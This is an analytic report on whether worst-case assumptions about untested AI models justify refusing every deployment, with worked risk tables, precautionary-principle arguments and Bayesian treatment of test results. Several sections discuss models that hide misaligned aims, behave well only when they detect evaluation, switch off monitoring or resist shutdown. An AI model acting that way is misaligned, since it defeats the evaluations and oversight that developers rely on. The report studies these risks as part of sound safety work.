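# Why assuming the worst about untested AI models forbids them all, and which cautious assumptions do not

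## What it means to assume the worst about an untested model

Before releasing a new AI model, developers test what it can do, such as finding security holes in software, and how it behaves when it has a chance to do harm. Evaluators interpret the results using what they learned from earlier models. This is difficult when the new model's abilities go beyond those of any model evaluated before, because nobody knows how far the experience with weaker models applies. In this report, such a model counts as untested even if evaluators have run many tests on it. Someone must still decide whether people may use it. One cautious policy is to assume the worst, which means treating the model as if it will do all the harm it can.

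Developers face this decision now. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for the news site Axios on the worries of staff at both companies. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian account of the same story, the unreleased models surpass every released one in mathematics, science and AI research, but staff found them harder to control in internal tests. Some may never reach the public. Neither company has announced a general halt, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the story came out. It had earlier postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to gain time to meet its safety criteria. Anthropic also told Axios that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk, so "deployment" has to include internal use.

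### Capability, propensity, misalignment

A model's capability is what it can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes propensity as what a model tends to do. A locksmith, for example, has the capability to open the neighbours' front door but very little propensity to do so.

There is some evidence that capability and propensity can vary separately in language models. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested what models would do if they had dangerous tools and were under pressure, and found that general capability had little to do with how safely a model behaved. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) covers much milder traits, including introversion, risk aversion and a habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. Adding such traits to a capability-only predictor of model performance usually improved it by 0.02 or 0.03, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.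 That gain is small, and it is little evidence about catastrophic intentions. More relevant here, when the researchers prompted a model towards a trait, the requested and measured levels correlated at 0.9 or higher in most cases. A propensity therefore depends partly on the situation, so it makes sense to estimate it for a particular deployment.

Misalignment is a broader notion than the propensity at issue in what follows, which is a tendency to attempt seriously harmful action. In one of the senses that *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes, a system is misaligned if its behaviour or objectives deviate from a specified target, such as its developer's intentions, whether or not any harm results. An aligned system can still cause harm by accident. A chatbot that flatters its users against its developer's wishes is misaligned in this sense, even if it has no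 tendency towards serious harm.

### From a safety case to a number

A developer who wants to justify a deployment can write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and criticize how AI researchers have borrowed it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, whereas AI safety cases tend to argue, at the point of release, that tests found nothing bad. If that criticism is right, it applies most strongly to an untested model, because the tests are the part of the argument most in doubt.

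Calling a model "acceptably safe" requires a limit on acceptable risk. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as set out in *AI Act Documents*, commit to specifying criteria for acceptable systemic risk and using them to decide whether to proceed. The simplest numerical criterion is an acceptance threshold, τ, which is the highest probability of catastrophe at which the developer may deploy.

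The probability itself splits into two factors. Let p be the probability that the model attempts seriously harmful action over a given deployment. Let s be the probability that such an attempt succeeds, given the model's abilities, its access and the safeguards around it. Then

R = p × s

is the probability of catastrophe, and the developer may deploy if R ≤ τ. A close precedent is *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a policy memo which proposes that AI developers show two US government departments that a custom-built model is unlikely to be misaligned and also unlikely to cause harm if it is. The first factor differs a little, since a misaligned model might never attempt anything serious.

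Here are three deployments to carry through the argument. They are illustrative, and every number is invented, including the threshold of τ = 0.001.

| Deployment | Description | p | s | R = p × s | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small step beyond tested models, few tools | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | Allow |
| B | Larger step | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | Allow |
| C | Large step, broad access | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 | Refuse |

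If the values of p and s are best estimates, meaning the most probable values on the evidence with no shift towards caution, A falls below the threshold by a factor of 100, B falls below it by a factor of only two, and C exceeds it twentyfold. The developer could bring C down to the threshold by cutting s from 0.4 to 0.02, say by removing most of the model's access, or by finding good reason to believe that p is 0.0025 rather than 0.05. Security engineers can restrict access, but revising p requires learning about the model's dispositions, which is a much less familiar task.

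### What the two factors leave out

Neither factor covers everything that could go wrong. p counts only attempts that come from the model, so it omits accidents and users who use an obedient model to cause harm. It also doesn't distinguish a model with a stable hidden aim from one that turns harmful in some rare and odd situation. And it grows with exposure, because a year of heavy use offers more occasions for an attempt than a week's trial.

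s packs several things together. The model of risk in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps capability, autonomy, external access and the weakness of safeguards apart, with misalignment as a further variable, and gives no numerical probabilities at all. Most of that list disappears into s, which means that two deployments with the same s may need quite different repairs. There is a trap in estimating it, too. The formula needs the success rate of the attempts that the model would really make. A model that acts only when its chances are good will make few attempts and succeed in many of them, so a developer who measures success in attempts staged at random moments will get a figure that is too low.

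Safety engineers normally define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but R leaves out severity. Defining in advance how bad a harm must be to count as a catastrophe gets around this. One definition that Feakins and colleagues cite starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They also point out that without such a definition, the severity of human extinction looks infinite, so even a negligible probability of it seems enough to rule a model out. British safety regulation deals with this by requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an operator stop once further reductions would cost grossly more than they gain. A fixed τ is cruder because the formula has no term for the good a model might do, so whoever sets τ has to take that into account.

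Writing the numbers down lets readers challenge the assumptions one at a time, even if so much is missing that the numbers may look falsely precise. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) contains a good example. If the odds that an AI is misaligned start out even, and a misaligned AI would misbehave on 1% of inputs, independently each time, then about a thousand tests without misbehaviour bring the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000. Writing out the calculation makes it easy to see that the result depends on the AI misbehaving at random, and at the same rate in tests as in use. Both assumptions might be false for an AI with a strategy.

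### Why an engineer reaches for the worst value

Suppose the developer has no good basis for estimating p. Engineers in this position usually assume a pessimistic value and check whether the system still passes.

The habit has a long history in nuclear safety. For the UK's Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum, in *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a conservative assumption is one that should put the result on the safe side of the best estimate. If the best estimate of a worker's radiation dose in an accident is 15 millisieverts, the conservative figure might be 60. A worst case goes further, because it implies that no credible case is worse. (The forum notes that "best estimate" itself is ambiguous between the mean, the median and the most common value, and prefers the mean. The difference matters when a small chance of a very bad value pulls the mean upwards; in A, B and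 C, assume that they coincide.)

Engineers assume the worst partly for convenience. If a site holds many sealed radioactive sources, it's simpler to treat every one as though it were the strongest than to analyse each separately, and this often does no harm. The more important reason is uncertainty, especially where there may be a cliff edge, a point past which things suddenly get worse. The forum's example is a radioactive liquid of varying strength. An analyst who works with the average may miss that the strongest batches heat themselves, and so can cause kinds of accidents that an average batch can't. Similarly, s might rise slowly as AI models become more capable, but could jump at the point where a model is just able to switch off its own monitoring. The forum advises particular care about cliff edges with novel technology.

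According to *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), early analysts chose unfavourable values for everything to make up for what they didn't understand about the physics. They now rarely do so, and the agency suggests it only where scientific knowledge and experimental support are limited. Analysts now tend to use best estimates where data are plentiful and conservative inputs where data are scarce. By that standard, the propensity of an untested model is an obvious candidate for a conservative value, and a developer who uses one is following respectable practice.

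But when conservative values are combined, their overestimates multiply. In an example from the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum, three inputs, each set ten times worse than its best estimate, together make the calculated dose 1,000 times too high. Engineers at one site overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and had a new interlock fitted to keep the door shut when fuel was present. When they brought fuel up the ramp to check it, the door still opened because the radiation was too weak to trip the interlock.

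If the developer assumes both p and s are ten times worse for each of the three deployments, A comes out at 0.001, which is exactly on the threshold and still allowed. B rises to 0.05, so the developer refuses it. For C, s would rise from 0.4 to 4, which is impossible for a probability. Even with s capped at 1, C comes out at 0.5. A tenfold margin is severe enough to rule out B, but it still separates a small step from a large one.

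A worst case need not leave any such separation. That depends on which values count as credible, and in a nuclear plant people can use measurements to judge this. The forum cites 10,000 consignments of waste with an average activity of 0.3 gigabecquerels, where the highest on record was 29. That is about a hundred times the average, but it is finite and was measured. Nobody has a comparable record for the intentions of a model unlike any tested before. Without a basis for a lower limit on credible values of p, the worst value is the top of its scale. This gives the maximal-propensity assumption, which sets p = 1 and means the model will attempt the worst it can. A developer equally unsure of the model's abilities may add the unbounded-ability assumption, which sets s = 1 and means any attempt succeeds whatever the safeguards. Together they make R equal to 1 for A, B and C.

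### An early statement, and its way out

Few people have proposed anything so stark. An influential early version of the idea appeared in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper considers harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It divides the evaluator's task into finding out whether a model is capable of such harm and whether it has the propensity to cause it. Its "simple heuristic" is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse, misalignment or both.

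Leaving misuse aside, the heuristic sets p in the formula to 1 and classifies the model by what it could achieve. The developer may still deploy a model classified as "highly dangerous", but Shevlane and colleagues asked for very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment evaluations, that the model will behave as intended. Evaluators would look for signs such as the pursuit of long-term goals that nobody gave the model, resistance to being shut down, or collusion with other AI systems. The developer would also widen access gradually as evidence of safety accumulated. The assumption that p is 1 is therefore a starting point that evidence can later change.

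This way out depends on the alignment evaluations, which the same researchers expected to be the hardest part to build. A model's claim that it doesn't mind being shut down is very weak evidence of what it would do if it could actually prevent the shutdown, and a model that understands its situation could deliberately behave well until the evaluation ends. Two years later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still described the science of measuring propensities and capabilities as nascent, and current tests as generally insufficient to rule out a given harmful behaviour.

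The 2023 heuristic also does not set a value for s. It assumes bad intent, but the label applies only after someone has measured the model's abilities, and a model too weak to cause extreme harm does not get the label, whatever its intentions. A developer can therefore still make an inability argument, which is the claim that a model is safe because it could not cause the harm even if it tried. A developer who also sets s to 1 can no longer make that argument.

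## How the assumption gives every model the same verdict

Setting both factors to 1 gives an argument short enough to write out in full:

1. An untested model will attempt the worst it can, so p = 1.
2. Nobody has measured a limit to its abilities, so any attempt succeeds whatever the safeguards, and s = 1.
3. The developer may deploy only if R ≤ τ, and τ is below 1.
4. R = p × s = 1, which is above τ, so the developer must refuse to deploy any untested model.

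The conclusion follows from the premises for any threshold below 1. A developer willing to accept a 99% chance of catastrophe must refuse to deploy the model, just like one willing to accept 0.1%. It's hard to object to a threshold below 1, since a threshold of 1 would allow a deployment that was certain to end in catastrophe. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject an assumption about the model.

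There are reasons for both assumptions, but those reasons support weaker claims. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a model called CWM, warns that unsafe propensities tend to emerge unpredictably as models scale. If so, a developer can't count on a new model to behave as well as its predecessor did. But unpredictability is a reason to be unsure about p, and p = 1 expresses complete certainty. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) defends worst-case analysis of highly capable systems on the grounds that they are powerful optimizers, which seek out edge cases when their objectives conflict with human values. That is a reason to expect a misaligned model's attempts to succeed, but it doesn't show that the model is misaligned.

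The lack of a measured limit also does not by itself justify setting s = 1. Because s depends on access and safeguards as well as ability, setting it to 1 means assuming the worst about all three. Developers can be pessimistic about ability alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", a level of cyber capability that could cause severe harm. OpenAI tightened its security controls. It later concluded that Astra did meet the threshold but still released it, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, whether from misuse or misalignment. OpenAI may have misjudged those protections, but it did not assume they would fail.

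### What each assumption contributes

Here are deployments A, B and C again, with τ = 0.001. Each cell gives R and the verdict.

| Deployment | Best estimates | p = 1, s measured | p estimated, s = 1 | p = 1, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00001, allow | 0.01, refuse | 0.001, allow | 1, refuse |
| B | 0.0005, allow | 0.05, refuse | 0.01, refuse | 1, refuse |
| C | 0.02, refuse | 0.4, refuse | 0.05, refuse | 1, refuse |

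If the developer assumes only that p = 1, R equals s. All three deployments fail, but they keep their ranking, and A is much closer to passing than C. If engineers restrict A's tools until s falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the developer can deploy it. B would need a fiftyfold cut in s, and C a four-hundredfold cut. So the maximal-propensity assumption rules out all three deployments here only because none of them has strong enough safeguards.

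If the developer assumes only that s = 1, R equals p, and A passes as it is. The developer refuses every model only when it assumes both s = 1 and p = 1. In practice, adding s = 1 to p = 1 causes most of the problem, because it rules out the inability argument, which depends on what a model can do, and that is easier to measure than what it would do.

Giving every untested model the same values leads to the same verdict for all of them, even when those values are below 1. Suppose a developer assigns p = 0.05 and s = 0.05 to each model. R is then 0.0025 every time, and the developer refuses them all. With 0.03 for both, R is 0.0009, and the developer allows them all, including C, which the developer would have refused using the best estimates. The degree of pessimism only determines which verdict the models share, and values of 1 guarantee a refusal at any threshold below 1.

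A model from economics shows how much room is left when someone assumes hostility but can still limit influence. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, imagine a designer deciding which patient attributes to reveal to an AI that recommends treatment and may be either helpful or hostile. Correctly treating a patient is worth 1, wrongly treating one costs 1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Say that 30% of patients need the treatment, and the designer reveals an attribute that picks out a share q of them, up to 30%. At best, a helpful AI gets that share correctly treated, for a gain of q. At worst, a hostile one gets the same share wrongly treated, for a loss of q. If α is the weight on the hostile case, the expected payoff is

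(1 − α)q − αq = (1 − 2α)q

so once α is above one half, the designer does best to reveal nothing. That looks like another blanket refusal. But even at α = 1, the loss is only q. A designer who could tolerate mistreating 10% of patients can reveal an attribute that isolates 10% and know that the damage stops there.

The cap holds because the designer knows from past data that only 30% of patients need treatment, so the AI can't claim that the other 90% do. It fails when the share who need treatment is closer to half. If 40% need treatment and the designer reveals an attribute that splits patients 40 to 60, a hostile AI can report that two thirds of the larger group need it when none of them do. The designer then mistreats 60% of patients instead of the expected 40%. A developer who wants to measure s has the same problem and needs to work out what a hostile model could do with its access,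 which may be much more than the intended use suggests.

### Equal verdicts, lost rankings and no gradient

It can be right to refuse every model, just as an examiner can be right to fail every student in a weak class, as long as better work would have received different marks. The problem with setting both factors to 1 is that every model gets the same result, even if it is better than the others.

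One result is that the developer can no longer rank the models, which matters even if it deploys none of them. A company with a single high-security facility has to choose which model to move there first, and a company with few security engineers may want to start with the deployment that's nearest to passing. Setting p = 1 and measuring s identifies C for the first choice and A for the second, but setting R = 1 for all three gives no basis for either choice.

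A defender of the assumption could use the worst case for the verdict and best estimates for everything else. This restores the ranking, and it's a reasonable way to run a company. But the defender then concedes that the best estimates contain useful information about which model is more dangerous. If they are good enough to decide which model needs the most protection, the defender needs to explain why they shouldn't affect the verdict.

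The developer also gains nothing under the rule by making the models safer. The rule has no gradient, meaning that the calculated risk stays the same when someone improves the things the actual risk depends on.

When s falls a little, R falls by p times as much (∂R/∂s = p), and when p falls a little, R falls by s times as much (∂R/∂p = s). For deployment C, with best estimates of p = 0.05 and s = 0.4, cutting s by 0.1 through better safeguards lowers R by 0.005, and cutting p by 0.01 through better training lowers it by 0.004. Since both improvements lower R, the developer can compare their costs.

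Now let x be the effort that goes into safeguards and t the effort that goes into training the model to behave. The returns on effort are

dR/dx = p × ds/dx and dR/dt = s × dp/dt

The maximal-propensity assumption fixes p at 1 however much training the model gets, so dp/dt is zero and training doesn't reduce the calculated risk. Safeguards look twenty times as valuable for C as before, because the multiplier p has risen from 0.05 to 1. A developer who believed this would put everything into containment and nothing into alignment. If s is also fixed at 1, ds/dx is zero and containment doesn't reduce the calculated risk either. The calculated risk remains 1 even though cutting off C's access may lower the true risk.

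A cautious assumption can still distinguish safer options from more dangerous ones. Toxicologists often take the exposure that proved acceptable in animals and divide it by an uncertainty factor, usually 100, to get an acceptable dose for humans, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Even with so large a margin, if animals tolerate twice as much of one substance as of another, its human limit is twice as high, and a chemist who makes a substance less toxic raises its limit.

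### Rules that ignore probabilities

Several precautionary principles, which try to turn "better safe than sorry" into rules that regulators can use, also make the probability of a catastrophe irrelevant so long as it isn't zero. The philosopher Martin Peterson formulated one in 2003 that rules out any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some threshold. It would exclude A, B and C without assuming that catastrophe is certain. Simon Caney's argument about climate change is closer to setting p and s to 1, since he treats plausible violations of human rights as if they were certain. He does this only when some other course of action avoids them, though, and withholding a model may have dangers too.

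Most defenders of precaution want a less absolute rule, but Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that one is surprisingly hard to get. He treats the principle as a rule for choosing between risky policies, and points out that without some qualification, even a tiny increase in the risk of catastrophe could outweigh any benefit. Defenders can avoid this by ignoring small differences in risk or risks below a threshold. They usually also accept that better prospects of something good can make up for some increase in catastrophic risk. Stefánsson's example of this trade-off is AI research, which most people support despite warnings of catastrophe because they hope for safer roads and better medical diagnoses.

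His first result is that a rule that ignores small differences and accepts such trade-offs violates transitivity, the requirement that if Z is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as X, then Z is at least as good as X. Suppose a developer ignores differences in risk below 0.001 and considers a series of upgrades, each of which adds 0.0005 to the risk and enough usefulness to make up for it. Every upgrade is acceptable, so by transitivity the fourth version is at least as good as the first. But the fourth version is riskier than the first by 0.0015, which is too much to ignore, and the precautionary principle says to prefer the first. (The numbers are only for illustration. Stefánsson's proof uses comparisons of likelihood, together with the technical condition that a risk can always grow enough to count.)

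The rule with a threshold avoids that contradiction, but Stefánsson proves that, combined with a slightly weaker trade-off condition, it conflicts with the principle that an option at least as good as another in every separate part is at least as good overall. He stipulates that the parts don't interact, so the result doesn't depend on, say, two chemicals reacting with each other. A regulator might find each of several chemicals acceptable because its risk falls below the threshold, but find the whole set unacceptable because the combined risk exceeds it. Dealing with this would require a single decision covering every chemical that anyone might ever propose, which he regards as infeasible.

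The test R ≤ τ has the same weakness, even when the estimates are good. B passes with R = 0.0005, but three independent deployments like B have a combined risk of about 0.0015, which exceeds τ. A developer that approves them one at a time accepts a total risk it would have refused if it had considered them together.

These arguments don't refute a blanket refusal, because someone who rejects every trade-off between catastrophe and ordinary benefits avoids both contradictions. Stefánsson can only reply that such views are "too implausible to deserve serious discussion", and he admits that he has little hope of persuading the people who hold them. His proofs do show that defenders of a moderate rule must give something up to avoid the contradictions.

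The proofs also don't cover complete ignorance, where nobody can say which of two outcomes is more likely. A defender of p = s = 1 might claim to be in that position with an untested model. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection by Alan Randall to an earlier proof of Peterson's, which Stefánsson strengthened. Randall says the proof assumes that people can list the possible outcomes and estimate at least their relative likelihood, when precaution is meant for cases in which they can't. But the developer isn't completely ignorant about A and C. C goes further beyond the tested models and has broader access, so it's more likely to end badly, and setting R to 1 for both ignores that difference.

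### From deployment to testing and training

The argument is about deployment, but it also applies to internal use and testing, because if running the model is hazardous, it is hazardous when employees or evaluators run it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes how a breach during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in July reached the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. The same month, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had produced failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

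Existing safety policies cover the development of models as well as their release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and describes them as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying models acceptable. A developer can comply with these policies by reducing the risk. But if we assume that every attempt to cause harm succeeds whatever the safeguards, no safeguard will satisfy the requirement, and the developer can comply only by stopping development.

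In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers reward it for success, so the model is already acting during training. The hazard would begin when its abilities pass those of earlier models, but that point is hard to identify. Developers can't test for it, because under the argument they may not test a model that has passed it. They would have to predict the model's abilities in advance, perhaps from the amount of computing power, and end the run early with a margin for error. If the predictions were poor, they might not be able to start the run at all.

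OpenAI took a milder course in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold while it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations, which it hoped would "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Someone who assumes that p = s = 1 can approve of the hold, but can approve of the smaller runs only if they produce no untested model.

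A defender of prohibition might answer that testing is different because evaluators isolate the model and watch it closely. This reply is often correct, but it works only if isolation and monitoring lower s. A defender who relies on it has given up the assumption of unbounded ability, and needs to explain why similar precautions could never make some limited deployment acceptable too.

### Ways around the refusal

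Suppose the developer runs an untested model on a sealed computer, with no network, tools or other access. If nobody ever sees the output, it's hard to believe that s = 1, but nobody gets any use from the model either. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, a designer who reveals nothing to the AI likewise gets exactly the payoff of deciding without it.

A model can affect the world as soon as someone reads its output and acts on it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* gives an example of how much a harmless-looking answer can reveal. Someone asks a model to build a secure chat application and forbids it to attack software. The model recognizes that a widely used cryptographic library has an unknown flaw, so it uses an odd workaround to avoid one of the library's functions. The model hasn't attacked any software, but the workaround may show a reader where the flaw is.

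There may be useful work between these extremes. A model could write mathematical proofs for a mechanical checker, with people seeing only whether each proof was valid. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* accepts that worst-case analysis doesn't rule out success in restricted settings. It also discusses *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to use a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative guarantee, and objects that a sufficiently accurate world model is a lot to assume in an open environment. The proof checker avoids much of that difficulty because people see only a yes-or-no answer. But anyone who allows this setup is claiming that such an answer is too narrow a channel to cause a catastrophe. That claim is an estimate of s, and people who can make one for a very narrow channel can try to make one for a slightly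 wider channel.

Letting the threshold rise with the benefits helps much less. A developer might accept more risk from a model that could find new medicines than from one that writes advertisements. But with R = 1, any τ below 1 still excludes both, and a τ of 1 for the medical model would mean accepting a catastrophe the developer has assumed is certain. Weighing benefits directly against harms does rank the models again, but only by their benefits, since the assumed harm is the same for each. C's broad access could easily make it the most useful of the three, and it would then rank first even though it's the most dangerous on the best estimates. Stefánsson also considers variable thresholds, as a way to avoid the conflict between separate and joint decisions. He concedes that a threshold that varied enough would avoid it, but doubts that the resulting rule could guide anyone in practice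 without being ad hoc.

The developer could also confine the assumption to a narrow class, such as models that far exceed every tested one in cyber capability. Models outside the class would get ordinary estimates, so the assumption would no longer forbid every untested model. Every model inside the class would still have R = 1. Suppose B falls just outside the boundary, with R = 0.0005. A slightly more capable version falls inside, and its calculated risk is 2,000 times higher. That jump would make sense if the actual risk rose sharply at the boundary. Otherwise, tiny differences in measured ability would decide the verdict without good reason, and developers would have a strong motive to score just below the boundary. To find out whether the boundary is in the right place, evaluators would have to test models on both sides of it, but the rule forbids them to run any model inside the class.

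## Why no test result can change the verdict

Under the worst-case assumption, a developer who tests a new model and finds that it behaves impeccably must still refuse to deploy it. People defend this refusal in different ways that are easy to confuse. They may say that the matter is already settled, that a dishonest model would have passed too, or that nobody knows enough about the new model to interpret the result. These are separate problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

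All of them concern how a test result should change p. To keep the arithmetic simple, call a model misaligned here if it would attempt seriously harmful action in the deployment under consideration, and aligned if it wouldn't. That is narrower than the usual meaning, but it makes p the probability that the model is misaligned. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

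new p = pL / (pL + 1 − p)

The likelihood ratio L is the probability of the result if the model is misaligned, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is aligned. A result with L below 1 lowers p, and one with L above 1 raises it. If misaligned models pass a test 30% of the time and aligned models pass it 95% of the time, a pass has L = 0.3/0.95, or about 0.32.

### Certainty

If p = 1, then 1 − p is 0 and the formula gives L/L, which is 1 whatever the test found. Statisticians warn against this with Cromwell's rule, the advice never to give a probability of 1 or 0 to anything that logic alone doesn't settle. The *Cromwell's Law* page from Understanding Uncertainty, a Cambridge University programme on risk, traces the name to Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Dennis Lindley, the statistician who named the rule,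 thought people should leave a tiny probability even for the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise even an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese couldn't change their minds.

A developer who starts at p = 0.999999, allowing one chance in a million that the model is aligned, will be just below 0.001 after 18 independent passes of the test above, but a developer who starts at 1 will still be at 1 after 18 million. Failed tests don't change the second developer's estimate either, since catching the model in an act of sabotage only confirms what the developer was already certain of. If evaluators got a result that no misaligned model could produce, L would be 0 and the formula would give 0 divided by 0.

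The same applies to s. A developer who is certain that every attempt succeeds can't learn anything from expert testers who attack the safeguards for months and fail.

### A misaligned model that passes as often as an aligned one

A developer who obeys Cromwell's rule might start at p = 0.1. p then falls to about 0.034 if the model passes and rises to about 0.61 if it fails. But if misaligned models hide their aims well enough to pass 95% of the time, just as aligned ones do, then L = 1 and the test is useless even for this developer, because p stays at 0.1 after any number of passes.

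If a pass leaves p at 0.1, aligned and misaligned models must pass equally often, so a failure leaves p at 0.1 too. In general, the possible values of p after a test, weighted by the probability of each result, must average to its value before the test. A sceptic therefore can't consistently count failures as evidence of misalignment and give passes no weight, but can give passes very little weight. Suppose aligned models never fail a particular test and misaligned ones fail 5% of the time. A failure then proves misalignment, while a pass only lowers p from 0.1 to about 0.095.

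Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, the safety testing report published with the model in 2025, drew an objection of this kind. A critic asked whether Anthropic wouldn't have observed the same things if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. The critic also suspected that developers test many versions of a model during training and adjust it until it passes, in which case the released model is bound to pass. If each version of a misaligned model has an independent 30% chance of passing, there's a 97% chance that at least one of ten versions will, so hearing only about the final pass tells a reader almost nothing about whether the model is aligned.

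Some of the people who had worked on the assessment replied that they had done more than train the model against a fixed set of tests for the most worrying behaviours. They shared the concern about deception, but they had also examined early versions of the model and similar past models, and they thought a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some point. This gives a reason to think that L is below 1. If a misaligned model has a 95% chance of avoiding a slip in each of 20 independent checks, it has a 36% chance of getting through all of them. An aligned model has no hidden aims to reveal, so a clean record would lower p from 0.1 to about 0.038. The argument is weaker for a model capable enough to hide its aims from the start. The people who replied also said that the assessment was never meant as a safety case. In their view, Claude Opus 4 was safe to release because it wasn't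 capable of causing a catastrophe, which is an inability argument.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalises the worry for models with evaluation awareness, meaning that their behaviour can depend on cues that distinguish tests from ordinary use. Any test suite covers a finite number of interactions, so a model might behave exactly like an aligned one in all of them and differently elsewhere. Good behaviour in the tests therefore can't show whether a model is aligned or only behaves well in those tests. The result assumes that the model can vary its behaviour in this way and that evaluators see only its behaviour.

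To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply perfectly when the context contained explicit signs of evaluation. Its behaviour diverged when the context only implied an evaluation. Ordinary supervised training was enough to produce this. The demonstration doesn't show how often such a policy arises by accident, which a developer needs to know to choose a value for L.

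The proof allows p to fall when a model passes tests. Suppose the initial 0.1 consists of 0.08 for clumsy misaligned models, which pass 30% of the time, and 0.02 for perfect hiders, which pass as often as aligned models. One pass lowers p to about 0.048, and five lower it to 0.022. After that p hardly changes, because the clumsy models are almost ruled out and further passes can't separate the hiders from the aligned models. Behavioural testing has cut p by more than three quarters, but with s = 1 the developer would need p to be 0.001 or less, and more testing of the same kind can't get it there.

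### Complete ignorance

Some developers would reject both p = 1 and p = 0.1, and say that they simply have no idea what p is. Philosophers and statisticians often represent this state with a set of probabilities in place of a single one. The developer updates each value in the set by Bayes' rule and, to be cautious, makes the decision with the highest. Someone with no information at all starts with the whole range from 0 to 1, known as a vacuous prior. (A prior is a probability before the evidence comes in.)

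With pass rates of 30% and 95% again, some of the values in that range would change as follows:

| Prior p | After one pass | After five independent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.027 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A passed test lowers every value strictly between 0 and 1, but the top of the range stays at 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the proof. The new value of p depends continuously on the old one, and 0 and 1 stay fixed, so the updated values still cover everything in between. Removing 0 and 1 from the set, as Cromwell's rule requires, doesn't help. A prior of 0.99997 is still at 0.99 after five passes, and for any number of passes, some prior is close enough to 1 to stay above 0.99.

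This problem is called belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, was untroubled by it. He thought vacuous priors suited complete ignorance but had little practical use, and that priors close to vacuous could still lead to reasonable conclusions. The philosopher James M. Joyce also accepts it. In his example, which Vallinder discusses in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias watches it land heads 500 times in 1,000 flips. Their range of probabilities for heads on the next flip is still everything between 0 and 1. Joyce defends this result by arguing that someone so ignorant has no settled view of how the flips should change their mind, and can't learn without one.

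That defence doesn't fit the developer in the table. This developer knows the pass rates, and a pass raises the probability that the model is safe under every prior in the set except 0 and 1, yet the number that decides the verdict stays the same. Rinard's *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* counts the failure to learn in such cases as a reason not to spread belief over the whole interval. Xu's *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity* (2025) finds that what people end up believing may also depend on whether they first became aware of a possibility before or after they got the evidence. Two developers with identical test results might then disagree only because one thought of deception before testing and the other after.

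This isn't an objection to sets of probabilities in general. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that belief inertia isn't a problem for a large class of them. Walley proposed a state called near-ignorance, in which someone knows nothing about a coin's next flip but isn't completely ignorant about its bias. In a standard version of this approach, seeing 500 heads in 1,000 flips narrows the probability range for heads on the next flip from between 0 and 1 to between 0.4995 and 0.5005. But moving only slightly away from complete ignorance may not be enough to avoid belief inertia.

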